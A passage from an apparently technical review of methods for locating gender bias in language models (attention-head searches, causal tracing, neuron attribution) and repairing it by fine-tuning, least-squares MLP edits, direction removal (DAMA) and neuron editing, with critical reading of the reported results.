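The first term falls as the replaced heads push the model towards the other pronoun, and the second keeps the number of heads near ten. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of all words have moved from those of the unmodified model. It penalises a head whose replacement changes many predictions besides the pronoun, which neither of the other methods does. The method then selects the ten heads with the highest dials.

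The methods also differ in how they treat redundant heads. If either of two heads is enough to keep "she" ahead of "he", mediation analysis misses both. ACDC removes the first connection it tests, because the result doesn't change, and then keeps the other, because the result now depends on it. The ACDC paper confirmed this on a toy transformer built as an OR gate. DiffMask+ could in principle find both heads because it replaces heads jointly, but a related method that also learns a mask found only one of the two inputs in the toy model.

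### Cost and overlap

Chintam and colleagues describe huge differences in how much computing the methods need but give no run times. The table gives the author's own estimates, which assume that every method runs on all 5,083 sentences.

| Search | What it tests | Sentence runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation analysis, top ten | 144 heads, once each | 0.7 million |
| Mediation analysis, greedy (not used in this study) | about 1,400 combinations | 7 million |
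| DiffMask+ | all heads together, 200 passes through the data | 1 million, each with a gradient |
| ACDC | about 32,000 edges | 160 million |

Using fewer sentences would reduce the compute ACDC needs, but it would still need one test per edge. DiffMask+ needs far less compute than ACDC or greedy selection, though on a model this small it doesn't seem to need less than testing each head once. Its advantage should grow with model size, since the number of passes through the data need not increase with the number of heads.

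The three methods agree on five heads. Two random sets of ten from 144 would share fewer than one head on average, so the agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also not very surprising, because all three methods use the same sentences and the same word swap. Four of the ten heads from DiffMask+ appear in neither of the other sets, which Chintam and colleagues suspect is due to the KL term.

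### Retraining ten heads

For the repair, Chintam and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the balanced version of BUG, which has 25,844 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They trained on 90% of the sentences for at most 20 passes and used the other 10% to decide when to stop. The training objective was ordinary word prediction, which doesn't penalise bias directly, so any improvement has to come from the balance of the text. In each experiment they updated only the chosen components. Ten heads contain at most about 2% of GPT-2 small's weights.

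They measured bias on three sets of sentences, each time as the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 0.5 means no overall preference. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and covers more than occupations. In the Winobias sentences used here, grammar alone settles whom the pronoun refers to. The third set is the profession sentences used in the search.

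Two further tests check for damage to the model. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia articles. BLiMP tests whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. One part of BLiMP covers gender agreement, such as "herself" after a woman's name, and so checks whether the model gets factual gender right.

| Retrained part | Perplexity | BLiMP | Gender agreement | CrowS-Pairs | Winobias | Professions |
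|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2) | 23.69 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Full model | 34.16 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Ten random heads | 27.72 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| All attention layers | 28.22 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Last four attention layers | 26.67 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Whole ACDC circuit | 32.89 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
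| Heads from mediation analysis | 27.62 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Heads from ACDC | 27.62 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Heads from DiffMask+ | 27.84 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The figures are averages over five training runs. The CrowS-Pairs results are the best evidence for locating heads before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the heads that DiffMask+ finds lowers the score from 0.58 to 0.55, more than a third of the way to the unbiased score of 0.5. Fine-tuning ten random heads leaves the score unchanged, and fine-tuning the full model doesn't lower it either.

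Winobias gives the opposite result. Retraining the full model or the last four attention layers helps most. Retraining random heads does slightly better than retraining the located ones, though neither of those small gains is statistically significant. Even on the profession sentences, which the researchers had used to find the heads, the stereotypical pronoun remains more likely in 81% of cases after the best repair, a small but real drop from 84%.

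Chintam and colleagues conclude that narrow repairs harm language modelling only minimally. Perplexity rises by about 17% when the located heads are retrained, compared with 44% for the full model. But it also rises by 17% for random heads, so the smaller increase comes from retraining few heads rather than from choosing the right ones. The number of retrained weights isn't the whole explanation, because retraining the last four attention layers, which contain 48 heads, raises perplexity by only 13%. Gender agreement stays between 0.94 and 0.97 in all cases, which suggests that the repairs don't damage the model's handling of factual gender.

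The identical rows for mediation analysis and ACDC are suspicious. The overlap counts imply that the two methods' sets of heads differ by at least one head, and different sets are unlikely to give the same averages in every column. One row may be a copy of the other, in which case we can't use the table to judge which method finds better heads.

Research on factual knowledge also gives a more general reason to doubt that a successful search leads to a successful repair. Chintam and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that the layer where causal tracing located a fact did not predict where an edit would succeed.

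### Removing part of a head's output

Researchers can also change a located head without retraining it. According to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), Yang and colleagues (2025) masked a small set of biased heads and reduced measured bias with little loss of performance. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) compares this kind of masking with a gentler operation on GPT-2 and three other models.

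Jahan ranks heads by how strongly the model's loss reacts to small changes in their attention weights. For each of the top 20, the method collects the differences in the head's output between sentences with "he" and the same sentences with "she", then finds the four directions in which these differences are largest. Whenever the model runs, the method subtracts the part of the head's output that lies along those directions. A GPT-2 head outputs 64 numbers per word, so the other 60 dimensions are unchanged.

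In GPT-2, this reduced the gap between the probabilities of the two pronouns from 15.3 to 9.8 percentage points, while perplexity rose by 6%. Setting the top 20 heads to zero reduced the gap to 10.5 points and raised perplexity by 35%. The two repairs used rankings that overlap heavily, so the difference in perplexity probably comes from the operation itself.

The evidence that bias fell is weaker. The gap is an absolute difference between two probabilities, so it also shrinks if the model becomes less likely to predict either pronoun. The four directions come from swapping "he" and "she", so they may encode factual gender, and Jahan did not test whether the repaired models still use it correctly. Jahan used Winobias for the ranking, the directions and the main evaluation. On StereoSet, a separate collection that also covers race, religion and profession, GPT-2's preference for stereotypical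 sentences rose slightly, from 60.2% to 61.7%. Jahan treats StereoSet as unreliable and bases no main claim on it.

### Located heads on other prompts

Most of the heads that Chintam and colleagues found are in the last four layers, while the first six heads that Vig and colleagues chose are in layers 4 and 5. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the choice of dataset influences which heads a search finds. That is probably right, but the two studies also used different interventions. Vig and colleagues replaced attention weights in sentences with two occupations, while Chintam and colleagues replaced head outputs at the last position. A search for heads that move information to the last position will tend to find late ones, because earlier layers have to process a word such as "nurse" first. Using the same method and changing only the prompts would show how much the dataset matters.

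Another circuit in GPT-2 small gives more reason for caution, because a search restricted to heads would miss much of it. Mathwin and colleagues (2023) applied ACDC to sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model continues with "he". *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that heads 4-3 and 6-0 read from the name, MLP layer 7 processes the information at the word "is", and heads 9-7 and 10-9 pass it on to the prediction. MLP layers matter more in this circuit than in a well-known GPT-2 circuit that identifies which of two named people receives an object.

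The gender in that sentence comes from a name. In 2026 a student posted a small experiment on a forum, also on GPT-2 small, that compared gender implied by a name with gender stated outright. It used two sets of only 20 prompts each. One set uses gendered names, as in "Alice gave Bob the book because", where the student counts "she" as correct. The other states the gender, as in "Alex, who is female, gave Jordan the book because".

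Patching on the prompts with gendered names identified five heads. When the student set them to zero, the average logit difference for the correct pronoun fell from 0.107 to −0.038, so the model slightly favoured the wrong one. The student reports that the same ablation did no harm on the explicit prompts, and neither did removing the five heads that patching had identified on those prompts. The student concluded that the model handles implied and stated gender by different routes.

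This would fit Chintam and colleagues' explanation for their mixed results, that datasets with implicit and explicit gender bias may involve different components. But the experiment is weak support for it. A logit difference of 0.107 means that the correct pronoun was only about 11% more likely than the other to begin with, and "he" is a reasonable continuation if Alice gave Bob the book because he had asked for it. The figures for the explicit prompts also conflict, since the student gives a starting difference of 0.574 but the listed changes imply about 0.29. Ablating the five heads from the prompts with gendered names gives a difference of 0.359, which is slightly better than 0.29 but considerably worse than 0.574, so the main conclusion depends on which starting value is correct.

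### A stress test for claims about head roles

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked more systematically at whether a head keeps its role in a new prompt. It is not a study of gender bias. The tasks are arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, and the models are versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke separates four kinds of evidence:

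- Necessity: switching the head off damages the task.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can read task information from the head's activity.
- Repair: restoring the head's original activity in the same prompt undoes the damage.
- Transfer: moving the activity into a different prompt makes the model carry out the computation that the original prompt asked for.

One head in Qwen's first layer passes the first three tests for clock times. It belongs to a set of five heads whose removal damages these tasks far more than the others, and restoring its activity over the prompt repairs 82% of the damage from its removal. If the head carried the instruction "add", moving its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. This move raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but the corresponding rise was 1.34 in a control where both prompts asked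 for the same operation. The head's activity therefore seems to carry general information about the prompt it came from, rather than the instruction to add.

None of the heads in the transfer tests passed cleanly. A head can be necessary because it maintains context that the computation needs, without specifying the computation. Its activity can also contain task information that a probe can read but later layers never use. Ablation and probing give positive results in these cases, but there is no reason to expect the head's activity to produce the same computation elsewhere.

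Quirke's negative result is limited because the full transfer test covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and it examines heads, not MLP layers. In a check on Qwen, a known task signal raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The method might therefore miss a component's real role when the new prompt contradicts that role.

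Mediation analysis already moves activity between prompts when it patches "man" into a sentence about a nurse, so it tests more than whether a component is necessary. Quirke's controls would still be useful. A researcher could patch a head's output into "The nurse said that" from "The man cried because", and then from "The woman cried because". If both patches raised the ratio of "he" to "she" by the same amount, the head would be transferring something other than gender from the source sentence.

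## Rewriting MLP weights where the model processes occupation words

The repairs described so far changed attention heads, but a head can only copy information that is already in the vector it reads. If an MLP layer adds "female" to the vector at "nurse", a developer could instead change the MLP to stop this. Two teams tried this on models with 6 to 65 billion parameters, adapting other researchers' methods for changing single facts in a model. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, edited early MLP layers. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, edited late ones.

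### Corrupting the sentence and restoring one part

Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man". Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where models store facts, replaces the word with noise instead. It needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the experimenter runs "The nurse is crying because" and stores the activity of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the word embeddings, and the preference for "she" shrinks.
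3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but one component at one word position gets its clean value back.

The indirect effect is how much of the preference returns in the third run. Cai and colleagues measure the preference as the gap |p(he) − p(she)|. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 30 percentage points in the clean run, 5 in the corrupted run and 17 after restoring one MLP layer. That layer's indirect effect is then 12 points, about half of the 25 points that the noise removed.

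Adding noise to a word's embedding removes more information than swapping the word, because noise also hides that the word names a person. Limisiewicz and colleagues added noise only to the profession and made it three times as large as the normal variation of the embeddings, because less would leave some of the stereotype in place and more might hide too much else. Cai and colleagues used the same strength but added noise to every word. In their version, a component can therefore score well by restoring the information that a pronoun should come next, since the gap between the two pronouns' probabilities grows when both become more likely.

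Limisiewicz and colleagues also separated stereotypes from factual gender, which the earlier tracing studies did not do. Crowdworkers had given each profession a stereotype score x_s and a factual score x_f, each from −1 (female) to 1 (male). "Lifeguard", for example, has a stereotype score of 0.6 and a factual score of 0. The researchers then fitted

p(he) − p(she) = a_s · x_s + a_f · x_f + b

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama, a_s is 0.235, a_f is 0.320 and b is 0.072, so the formula predicts that "he" is about 21 points more likely than "she" after "lifeguard". Fitting the same formula to the restoration runs estimates how much of each kind of gender information an MLP layer restores.

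### Where the two studies agree

| | Cai and colleagues | Limisiewicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models traced | GPT-2 xl, GPT-J | Llama, 7B to 65B |
| Restored at a time | ten neighbouring MLP or attention layers | one layer |
| Effect at the occupation | early MLP layers | MLP layers 0–5 |
| Effect at the last word | late attention layers, in GPT-2 xl also late MLP layers | MLP layers 18–25 |
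| Layers edited in Llama 7B | 3–8 | 21–29 |

The layer numbers in the right-hand column are for Llama 7B, which has 32 layers. Both studies find that early MLP layers matter at the occupation word. Cai and colleagues tested this further by holding the MLP layers at their corrupted values while restoring the residual stream. Restoring the early layers then had almost no effect, so their effect depends on the MLPs. They propose that early MLPs add the gender association to the occupation and late attention heads carry it to the last word.

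The studies disagree about the effects at the last word, where Limisiewicz and colleagues find a strong effect of MLP layers and regard the effects of attention as mostly a reflection of it. The studies differ in their models, the noise and the number of layers restored together, so it is unclear which difference causes the disagreement. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited the late layers because these seemed to carry less information about factual gender, and because they expected an edit there to generalise better to professions it had not covered.

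An MLP layer applies the same weights at every position, so both edits apply to every word in the input. The positions only determine which inputs the researchers used to calculate the new weights.

### The least-squares edit

The second matrix of an MLP layer, W, turns the layer's hidden activity k, known as the key, into the output v = Wk. Cai and colleagues look for a new matrix Ŵ that gives occupation words a gender-balanced output and changes as little as possible for other text. Let W₀ be the original matrix, and let

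- E hold the keys at the occupation words, one per column,
- V* hold the balanced outputs wanted for them,
- P hold keys from other text, whose outputs W₀P should stay the same.

The objective adds up the squared errors on both groups, and the second term is the preservation term:

minimise ‖ŴE − V*‖² + ‖ŴP − W₀P‖²

To solve it, write Ŵ = W₀ + Δ, and let R = V* − W₀E be the change wanted in the outputs for occupations. The objective becomes ‖ΔE − R‖² + ‖ΔP‖². Setting its derivative to zero gives

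(ΔE − R)Eᵀ + ΔPPᵀ = 0

and therefore

Δ = R Eᵀ (E Eᵀ + P Pᵀ)⁻¹

This matches the published solution, which has V*Eᵀ − W₀EEᵀ in place of REᵀ. The formula gives the new weights in one step, without training the model.

The balanced outputs do require a search. For each sentence, Cai and colleagues used gradient descent to search for an output vector at the occupation word that makes the model give "he" and "she" equal probability and leaves the probabilities of all other words unchanged. They did this for 5,980 sentences written by the model, 20 for each of 299 professions. They estimated PPᵀ from Wikipedia text and spread the change over layers 3 to 8.

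### A two-dimensional example

*The numbers in this example are invented.* The first coordinate of each vector stands for "hospital" and the second for "female", and W₀ returns its input unchanged. The key for "nurse" is (1, 1), for "woman" (0, 1) and for "hospital" (1, 0). The edit should change the output for "nurse" to (1, 0), so R = (0, −1). The first coordinate stays correct in every case below, so the table shows only the "female" coordinate of each output.

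| Input | Before | Wanted | Only "woman" protected | "Woman" and "hospital" protected | Both protected, with ten times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| woman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| hospital | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.08 |

If P contains only "woman", then EEᵀ + PPᵀ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and Δ has the rows (0, 0) and (−1, 0). "Nurse" becomes neutral and "woman" stays female, as intended. But the edit achieves this by making "hospital" male, which nothing in the objective prevents. If "hospital" is added to P, the three requirements can't all be met, because the key for "nurse" is the sum of the other two keys. The formula then spreads the error equally over all three words. Giving preservation more weight changes "woman" and "hospital" less but leaves most of the stereotype in place.

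Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so such direct conflicts should be rarer. The balance still depends on the weight given to PPᵀ, which the published formula has no explicit setting for. Some later fact-editing methods allow only changes that have no effect on protected inputs. Such a method could make no edit in the example once both words are protected. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that large models lose old knowledge even under this restriction, because the methods can only approximate the set of harmless changes.

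The example also shows a risk for factual gender, because "woman" is protected only as much as its share of the Wikipedia sample allows. A safer objective would give words such as "woman" and "king" a separate preservation term, much as *PROSE* (2026), an edit against bias in predicted court judgments, gives separate weights to three groups of inputs. Limisiewicz and colleagues, who seem to draw on the same list of professions, excluded every profession with a clear factual gender from their edit. Cai and colleagues kept 299 of the 319 entries and describe no such step, so their edit probably pushes some of those words towards equal pronouns as well.

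### What the least-squares edit changed

The table shows the average gap between "he" and "she", in percentage points, before and after the edit.

| Model | Winogender | Winobias | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 12.3 → 5.2 | 19.9 → 9.1 | 23.4 → 7.5 |
| Llama 7B | 11.3 → 5.8 | 19.2 → 6.3 | 24.0 → 5.7 |
| Baichuan 7B | 10.1 → 5.3 | 18.9 → 7.2 | 21.1 → 6.4 |
| Llama 13B | 13.0 → 6.3 | 19.2 → 9.6 | 25.5 → 9.8 |
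| Baichuan 2 13B | 11.5 → 6.1 | 25.5 → 9.0 | 27.8 → 10.6 |

Cai and colleagues report an average reduction of 71.4%, but the 15 results in the table average 59%. The results for fine-tuning the same number of weights towards the same target average about 44%. The combined probability of the two pronouns mostly stays close to its value before the edit, so the edit does not simply suppress both. For Llama 7B on the profession sentences, however, it fell from 32% to 23%.

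The profession sentences use the same 299 professions as the edit. The gap shrinks by two thirds for these professions, but by only about a third for ten others, which the dataset labels as neutral. The edit therefore seems to work largely on the individual words it targets, and Cai and colleagues call its effect on occupations outside the edited distribution poor.

Repeating the edit in other layers tests the tracing result. In Llama 7B, the gap on the profession sentences falls from 24.0 to 5.7 points when layers 3–8 are edited, to 12.3 with layers 13–18, and to 18.0 with layers 25–30. On Winobias and Winogender, editing the top layers widens the gap beyond the original model's. These results support choosing early layers for an edit aimed at the occupation word. They provide little evidence about the late MLP layers at the last word, because all three edits were computed from keys at the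 occupation, and a change made there in layer 25 has few attention layers left to carry it to the pronoun.

The least-squares edit caused little loss of general ability in tests of everyday reasoning (COPA, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, PIQA, SIQA), judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). The largest drop in any of the 35 results was 0.5 percentage points. Fine-tuning GPT-J lowered its LAMBADA score from 69.1% to 42.9%, whereas the least-squares edit lowered it only to 68.6%.

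In the abstract, Cai and colleagues go further and claim that the edit fully preserves all other capabilities. But they did not test mathematics, programming, long answers or knowledge of specialist subjects. They also did not check whether the edited model still continues "The woman said that" with "she", or whether it still correctly identifies whom a pronoun refers to, since they used Winobias only to measure the gap between the pronouns.

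### Removing a direction instead

DAMA, the method of Limisiewicz and colleagues, has no target output for each profession. It looks for directions in a layer's output that carry gender and deletes them. For a single direction b of length 1, the new output is

v_new = v − (b · v) b

To remove several directions at once, make them the columns of a matrix B and the new weights are W_new = (I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ) W₀. The new matrix replaces the old one, so the model keeps its size and speed.

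In the two-dimensional example, deleting the "female" direction turns "nurse" from (1, 1) into (1, 0) and leaves "hospital" at (1, 0), which is better than the compromise that least squares found. But it also turns "woman" from (0, 1) into (0, 0), because the deletion applies to every input, whether the gender came from a stereotype or from the meaning of the word. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the new matrix is the best fit among those that write nothing along the deleted directions. Choosing the best fit protects information in other directions, but not factual gender that shares the deleted ones.

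The method finds the directions from prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because". For each prompt, it takes the key at the last word and searches for MLP outputs, or values, that would make the model predict "he", "she" or "they". Partial least squares, a statistical method, then picks the output directions that best link the keys to the values. The published description of this step can't be complete, because it pairs the same key with all three values after shifting the values to average zero, and a linear fit to such data would find no link. In Llama 7B, the method deletes 256 of 4,096 directions in each of nine layers.

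| Llama | Stereotype coefficient a_s | Factual coefficient a_f | Winobias accuracy | Winobias stereotype gap | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 59.1 → 57.3 | 40.3 → 31.5 | 26.1 → 28.9 | 69.1 → 68.3 |
| 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 70.5 → 66.4 | 35.7 → 31.1 | 19.8 → 21.0 | 70.6 → 70.3 |
| 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 71.0 → 63.7 | 36.0 → 26.7 | 20.5 → 19.6 | 72.9 → 71.6 |
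| 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 73.3 → 71.1 | 35.7 → 27.2 | 19.5 → 20.1 | 73.9 → 67.7 |

The edit eliminates the stereotype coefficient in the 7B model, but it also removes nearly 90% of the factual one. Both coefficients fall in the larger models too. In Llama 7B, the probability of "he" after "The boy stayed up because" drops from 54% to 9%. After "The nurse laughed because", the probability of "she" drops from 39% to 5%, while that of "he" rises only from 4% to 5%. The edit reaches balance partly by making both pronouns unlikely, which the coefficients cannot show because they depend on the difference between the two probabilities.

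The gap on Winobias is the difference between accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype and accuracy on sentences that go against it. In the 30B model, this gap shrinks only because accuracy falls more on the stereotypical sentences, from 89% to 77%, than on the anti-stereotypical ones, from 53% to 50%. These figures assume that the two groups are equally large *(the author's own calculation)*. In the 7B and 65B models, accuracy on the anti-stereotypical sentences rises by two to three points. On the gender part of StereoSet, all four models still prefer the stereotypical sentence in 66% to 69% of cases, about three points less often than before.

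Performance stays roughly the same in the 13B model, but the 65B model loses 6.2 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 4.0 on the harder part of the same test. Limisiewicz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance doesn't deteriorate in the larger models. Apart from perplexity, they measured general ability only with multiple-choice tests: ARC, OpenBookQA and the 57-subject MMLU, which they could not run on the 65B model. They did not test programming, free writing or worked mathematical solutions.

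Limisiewicz and colleagues also compared DAMA with MEMIT, the fact-editing method on which Cai and colleagues based their least-squares edit. Applied to the same late layers of Llama 7B, MEMIT reduced the stereotype coefficient only from 0.235 to 0.209. Limisiewicz and colleagues think such an edit affects only the professions it was computed from, and their test used others. The weak result of Cai and colleagues on new professions fits this explanation, though the layers and training targets also differed.

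### Trying to keep factual gender

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, added a safeguard for factual gender. They run the same templates with 219 stereotyped professions and with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen", and measure how strongly each direction in an MLP's output varies with stereotyped gender and with factual gender. They keep a direction if its link with stereotypes is weak compared with its link with factual gender, and delete the other gender-related directions. They prove that this removes stereotyped gender and leaves factual gender untouched if the two use separate directions, but they consider that condition unlikely to hold in a real model.

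In Llama 2 13B, a few directions are strongly linked to factual gender, while many are weakly linked to stereotypes. In layer 26, which is typical, the edit deletes 712 directions and keeps 12. This removes 99.6% of the measured link with stereotypes, but also 69.4% of the link with factual gender. Across the twelve edited layers, the loss of the factual link ranges from 54% to 69%.

The table gives the two coefficients, stereotype first and factual gender second, with and without the safeguard.

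| Model | Original | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 / 0.311 | 0.118 / 0.171 | 0.128 / 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 / 0.322 | 0.098 / 0.159 | 0.119 / 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 / 0.333 | 0.084 / 0.157 | 0.140 / 0.209 |

The safeguard keeps more factual gender in all three models, but also more of the stereotype. The ratio of the factual coefficient to the stereotype coefficient is a fairer comparison (again the author's own calculation). The safeguard raises it from 1.62 to 1.73 in Llama 2 13B, leaves it almost unchanged in Llama 2 7B, and lowers it from 1.87 to 1.49 in Llama 3. In two of the three models, the safeguard does little more than make the edit milder. This fits Veloso and Schütze's evidence that stereotypes and factual gender share components.

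The edit removes about 99% of the link between stereotypes and the output of twelve MLP layers in Llama 2 13B, yet half of the stereotype coefficient remains. Some of the bias must therefore affect the pronoun through other components, such as attention heads or the unedited MLP layers.

In some cases, general ability drops slightly more than with the original DAMA. Perplexity rises from 21.3 to 23.7 in Llama 2 7B but barely changes in the 13B model, and Llama 3's scores on the two parts of ARC fall by 3.6 and 2.0 points.

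Factual gender matters more in translation, because German and Czech mark it on nouns and articles. On ALMA-R, a translation model built on Llama 2, the edit with the safeguard reduced the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical professions from 30.5 to 22.6 points for German and from 26.3 to 18.0 for Czech. But the gap between male and female professions grew from 2.1 to 14.6 points for Czech. German prompts reduced the stereotype gap in Czech slightly more than Czech prompts did, which suggests that the two languages share part of the mechanism.

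### Stronger edits and other biases

*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains small extra networks to produce the weight changes. The training pushes the model to assign equal probability to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, with a penalty for changing the probability of meaningless ones. In Llama 3 8B, the edit changes the last two MLP layers and lowers the preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet from 72% to 49%, close to the target of 50%. But the model rates meaningful sentences as more likely than meaningless ones less often, down 13 points from 96%, and its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, falls from 70.0% to 65.2%. Xu and colleagues still describe the effect on general abilities as small or absent. They report that editing upper layers harms language modelling less than editing lower ones, whereas Cai and colleagues saw little harm from editing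 layers 3 to 8. The harm probably depends on the kind of edit as much as on the layer.

Neither Cai and colleagues nor the two DAMA studies checked what happens to biases about race or religion. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested BiasEdit and three other methods on ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias often made another worse or made the model less coherent. A repair tested only for gender bias may therefore have made other biases worse.

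### Editing code models at five levels of detail

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Code Large Language Models via Model Editing*, looked for the best size of unit to edit in models that write programs. Their prompts ask for functions such as "find_best_nurses", and their bias score measures how far the probabilities of "he" and "she" lie from a target for each profession, so lower is better. They choose the layer that shifts these probabilities most, then the module (a weight matrix) in that layer whose removal has the largest effect, and use gradients to pick rows of that matrix and finally single weights, which they call neurons. In CodeGen-2B, fine-tuning the layer lowers the bias score from 0.72 to 0.24, and the share of programming tasks solved at the first attempt from 20.7% to 13.3%. The results are 0.25 and 14.5% for the module, 0.37 and 21.1% for the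 rows, and 0.36 and 18.5% for the single weights. Fine-tuning the whole model gives the lowest bias score, 0.21, but the model then solves only 3.2% of tasks. Editing the smaller units thus preserves programming ability much better but removes less bias. The target is the factual score that Limisiewicz and colleagues use, which rates how far gender belongs to the meaning of a word. The edit therefore pulls most professions towards equal pronoun probabilities and not towards employment statistics, although Qin and colleagues say that their target reflects the real share of men and women in each profession.

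## Editing individual neurons in Llama models

Editing individual neurons involves a trade-off between bias and ability like the one Qin and colleagues found in code models. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, studied the original Llama-7B closely, then changed 50 neurons in each of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In this section, a neuron is either a hidden unit of an MLP layer or the corresponding number inside an attention head.

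### The CommonWords data

Yu and Ananiadou suspected that the older bias datasets were already in the models' training data, so they wrote a new one, CommonWords. It has 100 words in each of five categories (traits, actions, professions, hobbies and colours). Each word goes into four prompts, and each prompt has a male and a female version, such as "The nurse is a man" and "The nurse is a woman". The bias measure is the difference in entropy between the two versions. The paper doesn't define entropy for this dataset, but it seems to mean how improbable the sentence is under the model. For an unbiased model, the difference should be zero, and the male sentence should have the lower entropy in 50% of pairs.

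In Llama-7B, the male sentence has the lower entropy in 80% of the profession pairs and 94% of the trait pairs, with the other categories in between. This shows a general preference for male words, which is different from a stereotype. A model that gives "man" a higher probability than "woman" after every word would score 100% even if the probabilities were the same for nurses and guards, and a model with strong stereotypes in both directions could score 50%.

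### Two rankings of attention heads

Yu and Ananiadou ranked the heads of Llama-7B in two ways, using 2,000 CommonWords sentences. The logit-based ranking measures what a head adds directly to the prediction:

score(v) = log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x)

Here w is the predicted word, such as "woman", x is the residual stream just before the head writes to it, and v is what the head writes. The researchers compute the probabilities by applying the model's last step as if the network ended at that point. For the causal ranking, they set each head's weights to zero and measure how much the entropy difference shrinks.

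The top 20 heads in the logit-based ranking are mostly in layers 15 to 31, while those in the causal ranking come from all depths. An early head can have a large effect by feeding later components, and the logit-based score does not measure this indirect effect. Only four heads are in both top 20s, but two random sets of 20 from Llama-7B's 1,024 heads would share just 0.4 on average.

L18H7 (layer 18, head 7) has the largest causal effect, while L29H25 has the highest logit-based score. Yu and Ananiadou call L18H7 a "pivot" whose output already contains the gender bias, which later heads strengthen. The two rankings are compatible with this explanation but don't test it. A direct test would block the path from L18H7 to the later heads and measure how much of the bias remains.

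### Scoring a neuron

The same formula works for single neurons, because the output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_N v_N

Each v is a fixed column of the layer's second matrix, and its coefficient m is the neuron's activity, which depends on the input. Llama-7B has 11,008 such neurons per layer. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) illustrates one neuron's effect with a vocabulary of four words, which have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 before the neuron acts.

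| What the neuron adds to the four scores | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 (twice the activity) | 0.64, 0.03, 0.09, 0.23 |
| −6, −2, −2, −2 (opposite sign) | 0.00, 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |

The neuron makes the first word more likely when its activity is positive and less likely when its activity is negative. In the second row, the neuron's importance score for the first word is the logarithm of 0.20/0.03, or about 1.8 when calculated from the unrounded values.

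To test the score, Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons for each of 3,141 factual questions. The average probability of the correct answer in Llama-7B fell from 21.5% to 9.2%, a larger drop than with any of seven other scores. Zeroing the ten neurons with the strongest activity did not lower this probability.

This score finds what the paper calls value neurons, which lie in the deeper layers and contribute directly to the prediction. A separate score finds query neurons, the early neurons that activate the value neurons. It multiplies what a query neuron writes by the pattern that a value neuron detects, so it is high if the query neuron helps activate the value neuron.

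### Gender neurons and general neurons

Yu and Ananiadou applied these scores to two prompts. After "The nurse is a", Llama-7B ranks "woman" 15th among all possible next words and "man" 109th. After "The guard is a", it ranks "man" 4th and "woman" 189th. Four of the neurons that score highly on both prompts are what the paper calls gender neurons:

| Neuron | Words that positive activity favours | Activity for "nurse" | Activity for "guard" |
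|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 11, no. 17 | herself, woman, actress | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| MLP layer 14, no. 6938 | himself, male, boy | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| Head L18H7, no. 56 | himself, gentleman, Mr | −0.41 | 0.38 |
| MLP layer 20, no. 3114 | herself, mother, daughter | 1.09 | −0.03 |

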